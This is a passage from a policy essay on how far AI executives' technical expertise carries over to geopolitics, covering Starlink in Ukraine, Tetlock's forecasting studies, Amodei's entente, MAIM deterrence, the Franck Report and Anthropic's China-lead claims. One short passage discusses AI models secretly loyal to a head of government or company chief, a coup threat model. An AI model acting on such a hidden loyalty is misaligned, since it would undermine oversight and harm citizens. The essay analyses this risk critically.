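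Congress is the only body on the list that can both demand evidence from a company and examine its dealings with governments. The senators told Musk to preserve all records about Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine and to answer their questions by 30 November. On 20 November Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Musk that SpaceX had not responded substantively to his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. He said he would find it hard to keep supporting funding for SpaceX's government systems until he got answers.

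Jim Himes will have more power from January, when he is due to become the committee's chairman. Mollman describes one method, ring-fencing, which would block money for particular projects until SpaceX met certain conditions. It is unclear whether enough members would vote for it. The armed forces rely on SpaceX for launches and communications, so cutting the company's money would hurt them too. Such dependence gives a supplier influence and makes it hard for Congress to punish it.

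Journalists have uncovered much of what the public knows about these decisions. Reuters had to interview more than three dozen people for its investigation of Musk's satellite power, and it reported the Kherson order nearly three years after the event. In October 2026, Reuters and CBS News published opposite accounts of the Starshield restrictions within a week of each other, both based on unnamed sources. Reporters can't compel anyone to produce the records that would show which account is correct.

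### Would more state control be safer?

One argument against giving governments more control over the companies is that a company able to refuse government demands is a check on the state. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI break into a dead gunman's iPhone, because it believed that governments would use the same method on everyone else. Anthropic similarly refused to drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans. A government that wants to misuse AI has to persuade several companies and their engineers if those companies are independent, but only its own appointees if it controls them.

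*AI-Enabled Coups* strengthens this argument. A model secretly loyal to a head of government would be more dangerous than one secretly loyal to a company's chief executive, because a head of government already commands the army and the police. Cotra's remedy, models that obey the law, has a similar weakness if the executive branch decides what the law means.

But private refusal is a poor safeguard because it depends on the person in charge. The independence that let Apple protect its customers' phones also let Musk cut off Ukrainian troops near Kherson. Companies that want government contracts may stop refusing. And a company strong enough to resist any government would itself be the danger Cotra describes.

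The Silicon Valley legislators gave the most useful response to the uncertainty over Starshield. They wrote that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions alone or the president had restricted an ally's military communications, and they found both possibilities alarming. Congress could act without deciding which is worse, by requiring a named person at SpaceX or the White House to authorise any such restriction and inform the intelligence committees within days.

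## How far does technical expertise carry over to statecraft?

Musk apparently cut Starlink coverage around Kherson because he feared a Russian nuclear response. Whether that fear was reasonable depends on how Russia's leaders think, and running a satellite company gives little insight into that. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis make similar judgements when they tell governments how China will behave or which allies to trust with a model. They know more about AI than almost any official they meet, but we can't judge their political advice from that alone.

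### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing*, by the philosopher Ballantyne (2018), uses the term "epistemic trespasser" for an expert in one field who passes judgement in another without having its evidence or the skill to interpret it. One of its examples is Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He later claimed, in a campaign paid for by vitamin manufacturers, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such effect, he accused them of fraud.

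Ballantyne objects to experts who confidently answer questions outside their competence, but not to those who investigate such questions or make conditional claims of the form "if the other field is right about this, then that follows". Many important questions are also what he calls "hybridized", meaning that they belong to several fields at once. For example, a full answer to whether to sell AI chips to China requires knowledge of how much the chips would speed up training, of Chinese industrial policy, and of how governments have reacted to past embargoes, so diplomats who answer it alone are trespassing as much as engineers are.

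Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and thinks each of them seldom works.

- *The other field has nothing relevant to offer.* This is fair enough about astrology, but people usually have to know a field quite well before they can safely dismiss it.
- *My own field's evidence settles the matter.* If it did, the argument between the fields would probably be over.
- *My skills carry over.* Psychologists have often found that they don't. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. In another, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters of them gave a number.

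Skills carry over better when the new problem resembles the old one. Historians who did not specialise in America made better sense of documents about the Battle of Lexington than high-school students did, although specialists in American history did better still.

Experts who trespass on another field rarely notice they are doing it. Ballantyne explains this by the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject also tend to misjudge how little they know. Some psychologists have since argued that part of this effect is a statistical artefact, but his point about track records doesn't depend on the effect. An engineer who is wrong about a training run finds out within days or weeks, whereas someone who is wrong about deterrence may never find out. A chief executive can therefore have a long record of being right that comes almost entirely from subjects other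 than statecraft.

Ballantyne advises experts never to trespass on another field alone, but to have a colleague from that field test their answer. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are somewhat more lenient. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers accept, but that trespassing is justified only if the trespasser also knows whose opinions to take seriously, and how seriously.

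### How reliable are the political experts?

All this assumes that the other field has real experts. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Foreign policy is a good test case because the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent decades measuring how well its experts predict events. He began in the 1980s after noticing that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

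For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. By 2003 they had made about 28,000 forecasts. Typically, they gave a probability for each of three outcomes: that something, such as defence spending, would increase, decrease or stay the same. Tetlock compared these probabilities with what happened.

On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about a quarter of the time. Specialists were hardly better at forecasting their own region than other regions. Well-known experts did worse than obscure ones. Experts who explained most events by one big idea also did worse,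 so anyone who sees world politics mainly as a contest over AI has reason to doubt their own forecasts.

Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing on each country, and their forecasts were clearly worse than the professionals'. His results suggest that some knowledge of a region makes forecasts much more accurate, but that twenty more years of study add little. An executive who reads seriously about China might forecast its behaviour about as well as a China specialist, but one who has had only a half-hour briefing probably would not.

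Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions on world events, most of them resolving within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of several thousand volunteers and won easily. Most of the top 2%, whom they called "superforecasters", stayed well above average the following year, so luck doesn't explain their scores. They reportedly also beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information, though part of that advantage came from a better method of combining forecasts. Less than an hour of training in probability made ordinary volunteers about 10% more accurate. Political forecasting is therefore a measurable skill, but credentials are a poor predictor of it.

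These studies have limits as evidence about statecraft. Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, such as what China would do if the United States stopped selling it chips, and nobody can score the forecast for a policy that a government did not choose. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but their performance on conditional ones is still an open problem. Foreign-policy professionals also do much more than predict. Their work draws on knowledge that Tetlock did not test, such as which promises a government has already made, what wording the other side can accept, and whom to call in an emergency.

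### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Amodei set out his strategy in two essays. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only for a time. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), filled in the reasons. Put together, the argument has six premises:

1. AI may soon amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", able to do most intellectual work better than people can.
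2. A state that had this could overpower states that did not. Even nuclear weapons might not deter it.
3. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so whoever is ahead may pull further ahead.
4. Dictators now depend on people to carry out repression, and people sometimes refuse. With AI to do the work, an autocracy could become almost impossible to overthrow.
5. Democracies can't prevent this by stopping their own work, because autocracies would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement.
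6. Chips are the main bottleneck, and China is several years behind in making them, so democracies can delay it by refusing to sell.

He concludes that the coalition should pressure its adversaries with military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they find it better to join than to compete. In the best case, he imagines an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2026 he had added that democracies could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. He would also forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and he includes AI companies among those who might abuse the technology.

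Amodei's own work bears most directly on the first, third and sixth premises, though the first and third are still forecasts. The second is partly a military question, since it depends, for example, on whether AI could find submarines that navies can now hide. The fourth and fifth are mainly political. In 2024 he called the entente his "current guess" at the best approach, and said he was much less sure of his ideas about governance than about biology. He is more confident in the later essay, where he makes a judgement about diplomacy: he doesn't see how anyone could convince autocracies to stop, except possibly through an agreement on biological weapons.

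*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a fierce reply in Current Affairs, argues that autocracy describes how a country governs itself, and that whether it threatens others depends on how aggressive it is. The magazine considers the United States far more aggressive than China, citing Vietnam, Iraq and the seizure of Venezuela's president. The article adds that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. The word "entente" also recalls one of the two alliances that went to war in 1914.

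The objection is right about the logic, and political scientists have evidence on it. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks found that military rulers and personal dictators started more international conflicts than democracies did, but civilian one-party regimes, in which other party leaders can restrain the ruler, did not. So "autocracy" is too broad a category for Amodei's purpose. China long looked like the safer kind, but Xi Jinping has removed the limit on his terms as president and concentrated power in himself, which moves it towards the more dangerous kind. *Current Affairs* is also too generous when it calls China by far the more trustworthy of the two, since Beijing has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force.

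Amodei's best reply is that even if China is not aggressive today, a government's intentions can change within a year or two, while an unbeatable military advantage could last for decades. Chinese citizens could not vote out a leader who decided to use it. Amodei also thinks AI-enabled repression would be a catastrophe even without an invasion. He imagines a world divided, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, into blocs that are unable to conquer one another and hold populations with no way to free themselves.

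That reply is strong, but it applies to every government. American intentions can change too, and Amodei concedes that some democracies' safeguards are eroding. The reply better supports the claim that no state should have an unmatched lead in AI than the claim that democracies should have one. He would answer that someone will be ahead regardless of what anyone prefers. That answer depends on his third premise, and Lawfare has published an argument that competition over AI has no finish line.

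The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy flawed and contrary to American interests, mainly because nobody yet knows how to control AI that is much more capable than people. A country that won the race might therefore be the first to lose control. This technical question is closer to Tegmark's and Amodei's expertise than China is.

Amodei did take some of Ballantyne's advice. He thanks several people with foreign-policy experience for commenting on the second essay, including Richard Fontaine and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind. But Fontaine is also an Anthropic trustee, and comments on a draft are a weaker test than public criticism from a strategist with no connection to the company.

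The plan is least developed on what China would do while the coalition pulls ahead. Amodei expects China to accept a bargain eventually, but a government that expects to face an unbeatable opponent in three years has a reason to act before then.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Three other technologists, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, built a strategy around that reaction. "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025) argues that any great power would try to stop a rival from turning an AI lead into permanent dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang was head of Scale AI at the time.

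They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would threaten other states whether its makers controlled it or lost control of it. Those states would therefore threaten to disable any project that seemed close to producing it, at first covertly and as a last resort by force. Each side knows its own project is vulnerable, so neither makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence. The strategy also calls for governments to state clearly what would provoke a response, to avoid an accidental war.

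Strategists have found several places where the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence fails. The most basic is who has to act first. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither needs to act unless the other launches a missile. MAIM requires a state to attack in peacetime, based on what it thinks its rival is about to achieve. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes this as preventive sabotage.

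Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a closer precedent than the cold war. The strike destroyed the reactor, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had been rather aimless until then, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret one.

A rival's progress in AI is also much harder to detect than a missile launch, because it happens inside ordinary-looking buildings and part of it consists of ideas. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, each side could miss the signs that matter, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most fear a project in which AI takes over AI research entirely. Companies are handing that work to AI gradually, so there may be no single moment that a spy could report.

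Nuclear retaliation is also credible because no defence can stop all of it, while AI projects might become much harder to disrupt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that states could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Other critics, including Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that governments have enough foresight to play their part.

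Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers. Their answer on foresight is persuasive. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for AI dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Most international lawyers would probably disagree, since the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack and research is not one.

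The most important claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that states would threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommended it. If so, showing that these threats are dangerous does not refute Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because the danger exists anyway. This argument works well against people who find the strategy distasteful, but less well against the problem of observation, because rivals who can't see each other's projects clearly will make mistakes even if nobody had to recommend the strategy to them.

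RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives that rely less on anyone attacking first. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) takes a different lesson from the cold war, when the superpowers became less nervous once each could absorb a first strike and still respond. A country confident of surviving a rival's AI breakthrough would likewise have less reason to attack early. But nobody knows what such a breakthrough would consist of, so it is hard to say how much resilience would be enough.

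Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were not complete outsiders to defence. Schmidt had led the national commission on AI and, before that, a Pentagon advisory board. They asked what a frightened rival would do, a question strategists had mostly neglected, and their technical knowledge probably helped them see it early. Critics found weak points mostly in the parts of their paper about signalling, escalation and war, subjects RAND had worked on since the 1950s. This process was fairly close to the collaboration with colleagues from another field that Ballantyne recommends, except that those colleagues joined in after publication.

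### The Franck Report

Nuclear physicists faced the same difficulty in 1945, and enough time has passed to check their judgments. On 11 June, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the US government a report on the politics of the atomic bomb. They opposed a surprise attack on Japan because they thought it would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of the United Nations. They warned that without an agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first bomb, and other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years.

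The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to need about 20 years, largely because he thought they had too little good uranium. The Franck committee had judged it foolish to assume that a country covering so much of the Earth had no large uranium deposits. Three weeks after the test, before its analysts had learned of it, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

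The scientists' forecast was so good because it rested on things they understood. They knew that the basic physics was no secret, that Soviet physicists were capable, and that the first explosion would settle the hardest question for everyone, which was whether a bomb would work at all. They were also somewhat lucky, because Soviet spies at Los Alamos probably saved the Soviet program a year or two.

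Their political judgement was less reliable. The race began before the first explosion, because Stalin had started a bomb programme during the war and already knew about the American one. A demonstration therefore probably would not have won his trust, though nobody can rule it out. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, in a plan based partly on Oppenheimer's ideas. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

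Many scientists then concluded that the world had to choose between some form of world government and destruction. *One World or None* was the title of a bestselling book that they published that year. Eighty years later there is no world government, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The Franck committee had foreseen that a nuclear power might be tempted to strike first. It did not foresee that missiles hidden in submarines would make a first strike pointless. (The world also came close to nuclear war at least once, in 1962, so the pessimists may have been wrong only by good fortune.)

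Scientists with the same technical knowledge also gave opposite advice, so that knowledge alone did not settle what to do with the bomb. Five days after the Franck Report, a panel of four physicists that included Oppenheimer told the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war and that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. The panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power raised. John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the bomb and helped found game theory, reportedly wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an arsenal.

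### What technologists can say with authority

Groves's mistake has a recent counterpart. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

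Some forecasts were far off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025, Schmidt was one of the few people to predict rapid progress in mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium-class problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

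Superforecasters earned their name by predicting geopolitical events better than almost anyone, but their forecasts about AI were about as bad as the public's. Ballantyne's warning therefore applies to geopolitical forecasters judging AI as well as to AI experts judging geopolitics. There is no reason to expect expertise in AI to carry over any more easily.

The company leaders' success is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because they can see models that the public can't and can partly make their own forecasts come true by spending more. People who are always optimistic also look wise in a period of fast progress, and 18 months is a short test. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Amodei, Altman and Musk each wrong on a forecast for 2025. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code. By January 2026 he reported that it was writing nearly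 all of the code for some of Anthropic's engineers, so he was right about the direction but not the date or the breadth. Outsiders sometimes forecast well too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was close on most tests, including a very hard mathematics test on which forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. But forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking ability and is probably the test where an error matters most to governments.

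Most of these forecasts concern what AI can do. There is much less evidence on how well company leaders predict its effects on society. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and they were right. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and that period has not yet ended.

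Officials need technical advice. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The export order of June 2026 required Anthropic to distinguish foreign users from American ones, which the company had no ready way to do. An official who dismissed everything executives say as salesmanship or as outside their expertise would have been badly surprised by the events of the past two years. The table sets out how much weight executives' claims seem to deserve.

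| Kind of claim | Evidence | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do now | Developers test it first, and outsiders can repeat the tests | High, once someone independent has checked |
| What models will do in a year or two | Todd's scoring | Considerable, if officials allow for delays |
| How soon a rival could catch up | The Franck Report's forecast of Soviet progress | Considerable on the technology, less on spying and policy |
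| What AI will do to jobs or the balance of military power | Few forecasts have come due | Modest, and best shared with economists or officers |
| How a foreign government will respond | Tetlock's experts; the scientists' hopes for atomic control | No more than any well-informed person's |
| Which risks a country should accept | No forecast can settle it | None beyond that of other citizens |

Most strategic advice combines several of these rows. "China will match this model within nine months, so we should restrict exports now" draws on the third, fifth and last. An executive can speak with authority about the nine months and still be guessing about the effect of the restrictions, so officials would do well to ask for the forecast and the policy advice separately.

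In the summer of 1945, the Chicago scientists were the right people for President Truman to ask how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. His ambassador in Moscow was probably a better person to ask how Stalin would react to a demonstration of the bomb, although, given Tetlock's evidence about expert forecasts, Truman should not have relied too heavily on the ambassador's answer.

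## What would humility require of AI executives?

Oppenheimer's panel disclaimed any special competence in politics in the same short report that endorsed using the bomb. The disclaimer may well have been sincere, but it did not weaken the advice. Altman's similar disclaimer at Évian is open to the same doubt. Outsiders cannot see whether an executive feels humble, so it makes more sense to judge humility by conduct.

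### Three kinds of humility

Humility would require AI executives to recognise the limits of what they know and of what they are entitled to decide. They would also need to recognise that they may not be impartial when they stand to gain.

Suppose Anthropic's engineers have tested a model many times and are sure that it can break into hospital networks. Amodei would have no reason to sound unsure about that, and officials would be worse off if he did. But being right about the danger would not entitle him to decide whose hospitals get protection first. Humility is probably hardest here, because someone who is sure of a danger will hate waiting for a slower institution to act.

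Deferring to a government respects its authority, but it can also win contracts, so a company that defers may be as self-interested as one that refuses. An executive who mentions the company's commercial stake in every warning may lead officials to ignore a true one. An executive who keeps quiet out of modesty about their political judgment may leave a general unaware of a fault only the company knows about.

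Amodei had more standing to make one of his two objections to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause than the other. He doubted Claude's reliability in weapons, a modest claim about his own product that few people were better placed to make. When he complained about surveillance law, he was making a claim about what the law should be. He may have been right, but he had no more authority to settle that than any other citizen.

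### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke sorts the ways in which experts can advise. He imagines a visitor to a town who asks where to eat. An advocate sends the visitor to one restaurant. An honest broker describes all the restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor. (Pielke also has a "science arbiter", who answers factual questions such as which restaurant is nearest, and a "pure scientist", who explains nutrition and takes no interest in the choice.)

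Pielke thinks advocacy is respectable in a democracy if it is open. He objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts claim to be only reporting the science while using it to push one policy.

He also separates disputes that facts can settle from those they can't. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to live, so a reliable report of its path is nearly all they need. People who disagree about abortion disagree about values, and more science will not bring them together. A warning about a flaw in hospital software is much like the tornado report. The dispute over whether to hold back China's AI industry is closer to the one over abortion, even though people argue about it with charts of model performance.

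A chief executive with products to sell can't plausibly act as an honest broker on chip exports. Pielke thought the job suited a committee with varied views better than one person, and he admired Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment. Under his scheme, executives have a more modest duty to answer officials' technical questions plainly and to say when they start to advocate.

### Conduct that outsiders could check

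Anyone can score a forecast that has a date and a probability. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. An executive who published forecasts with dates and probabilities, and left the old ones up, would soon have a record that ministers could consult.

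Altman has shown some of this humility. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he admitted society and the economy were taking longer to adapt to AI than he had expected when GPT-4 came out in 2023. Few executives volunteer such mistakes. But nobody can tell how wrong he was without the original forecast in numbers.

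Executives could also publish technical findings separately from strategic advice. British and American government testers showed how to do this a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, also used to test Mythos Preview, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers called the results preliminary and recommended no policy. They explained that K3's overall hacking score was less certain because it came from a single test of 41 tasks, and that the American models had run without their usual safeguards. The testers had nothing to sell, so readers could use their results to check Moonshot's claim, noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), that K3 was comparable to the best American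 models.

A company that recommends a policy could state roughly how much the policy would be worth to it commercially. It could also publish a list of its leaders' meetings with foreign ministers and heads of government, including the subjects discussed and any promises made. British ministers already publish their meetings with outside organisations every quarter, and European commissioners publish theirs with lobbyists. The company could add secret talks after a delay. Some governments would dislike the list and might stop meeting the company, but it would fill a gap in the White House accord.

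Meta is the best example so far of a technology company accepting decisions from a body it does not control. Its Oversight Board, which Meta pays for through a trust, began hearing cases in 2020. The board can overrule the company on whether a particular Facebook or Instagram post stays up, but its advice on general policy does not bind Meta. In January 2025 Zuckerberg loosened the rules on hateful content and ended fact-checking in the United States, and the board later complained that the company had acted hastily.

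An AI company could let a similar board hear appeals from hospitals or countries that the company had denied access to a restricted model. Outsiders could then count how often the board overruled the company and see what the company did next. Obeying a court or the Commerce Department is weaker evidence of humility, because the company has little choice.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company listens to critics. In August 2025, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members included former senators from both parties, a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting defence secretary. Six months later, the company was in a serious dispute with the Pentagon. The council's advice isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it supported or opposed the company's position, or whether it gives the company criticism or just contacts.

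In 2019, Google appointed a more public council of eight outsiders. It dissolved the group after little more than a week, largely because employees objected to one member. Companies have the most trouble keeping critics their staff dislike, even though those critics may be the most useful.

Former officials bring knowledge that engineers lack. Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy at OpenAI, was once the Pentagon's acting under secretary for policy. But former officials answer to the company once it employs them, and they may share one outlook. A company that wanted to find weaknesses in its China policy could commission and publish a critique by a former diplomat who thinks the chip controls backfired.

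### A claim about the American lead

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In the summer of 2026, soon after Kimi K3 came out, he and Baker appeared on a Stanford University podcast, transcribed in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Chhabra said Anthropic believed the United States was six to nine months ahead of China. He said this gap "owes a lot" to distillation (training on a rival's outputs) and would probably be closer to 18 months without it.

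His answer contained four claims, which need different evidence:

- A measurement: the best American models are six to nine months ahead.
- A counterfactual: without distillation, the lead would be about 18 months.
- A strategic judgement: six to nine months of better hacking ability matters a great deal to national security.
- A value judgement: a longer American lead would "obviously" be better.

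#### The measurement

Researchers measure how many months a Chinese model lags behind American ones by giving many models the same tests, combining each model's results into one score, and finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. In its May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. GPT-5.5, the newest American model in the comparison, had more than twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

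Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI has its own index of general ability, and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch, applies a similar approach to hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute measures hacking too. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and counts from the day a model's weights become public. Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the leading open-weight models they cover are Chinese, so this is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones.

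| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, early 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026, five subjects | About 8 months |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2, summer 2026, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026, general ability | 95 days |
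| Alexander Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026, general ability | 93 days |

Chhabra's range closely matches CAISI's figure and Epoch's long-run average, but it is two to three times Raschka's figure for Kimi K3, the model that prompted the question.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which developers can prepare for. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick tests that suited it.

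The measured lag also depends on the date used. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Raschka's index, the model was 52 days behind on that date, 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, although it had not changed. Another Artificial Analysis index ranked it second, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

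Unreleased models could justify Chhabra's higher number. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private, and Anthropic knows what its own unreleased models can do, but Chhabra did not say whether he was counting them. He said Anthropic's view had stayed "pretty consistent" as new Chinese models appeared, although the AI Security Institute had just found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

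#### The counterfactual

If the US lead would be 18 months without distillation, distillation has shortened it by 9 to 12 months, or between half and two-thirds. Chhabra gave no method for this estimate.

Chinese companies distil on a large scale. According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three of them had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the resulting models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert expects DeepSeek's share to have had a negligible effect on its next model. He thinks Moonshot and MiniMax, which account for nearly all the exchanges, made much broader use of them.

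According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and the largest gains come later, when the model practises on tasks that a computer can mark. Chinese developers could also pay experts in China to write similar training data, though it would cost more. The author works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils from other models, and so has experience of the practice and a reason to defend it.

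Some evidence also supports Chhabra. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with so little computing power might be expected to trail by more than they do. Possible explanations include distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and good engineers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer list most of these as separate sources of Chinese progress. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is easier to stop than some of the others.

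The widest gap Epoch found after 2023 was 14 months, which is a reason to doubt the claimed 18-month lead. However, Chinese companies may have been distilling for much of that period, which could have narrowed the gap. Anthropic could test part of the claim by training two small models, one with another model's answers and one without, and publishing the difference.

#### The judgements

Chhabra had worked on national security in the White House, so he was within his expertise when he discussed it. But that experience gives him a different bias. He helped design the chip controls he now defends, so his reputation is at stake as well as Anthropic's revenue. The host, Colin Kahl, rightly asked whether the controls might be a fool's errand, but Kahl had also served in the Biden administration and introduced both guests as friends.

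A lead of months helps only if someone uses the time. By late May, maintainers had still not fixed most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so much of the lead time Mythos provided had passed without repairs. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei a related question: how does a marginal advantage in a frontier model become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter?

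The word "obviously" is the least humble part of the answer. Many Americans would agree with it. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, attacks a policy paper in which Anthropic urged Washington to slow Chinese AI down. A Chinese state newspaper would be expected to object, but a Brazilian or an Indian might also wonder whether a longer American lead would be good for them.

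The estimate was part of a campaign. In July Anthropic called for tighter export controls on the grounds that distillation was letting Chinese companies catch up, as reported by Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Chhabra argued for the controls on the podcast too, and listeners knew who employed him, so he was an open advocate in Pielke's sense. The unexplained 18 months is closer to stealth advocacy, because it sounds like a finding. A careful speaker in his position might have put the claim like this in December 2026:

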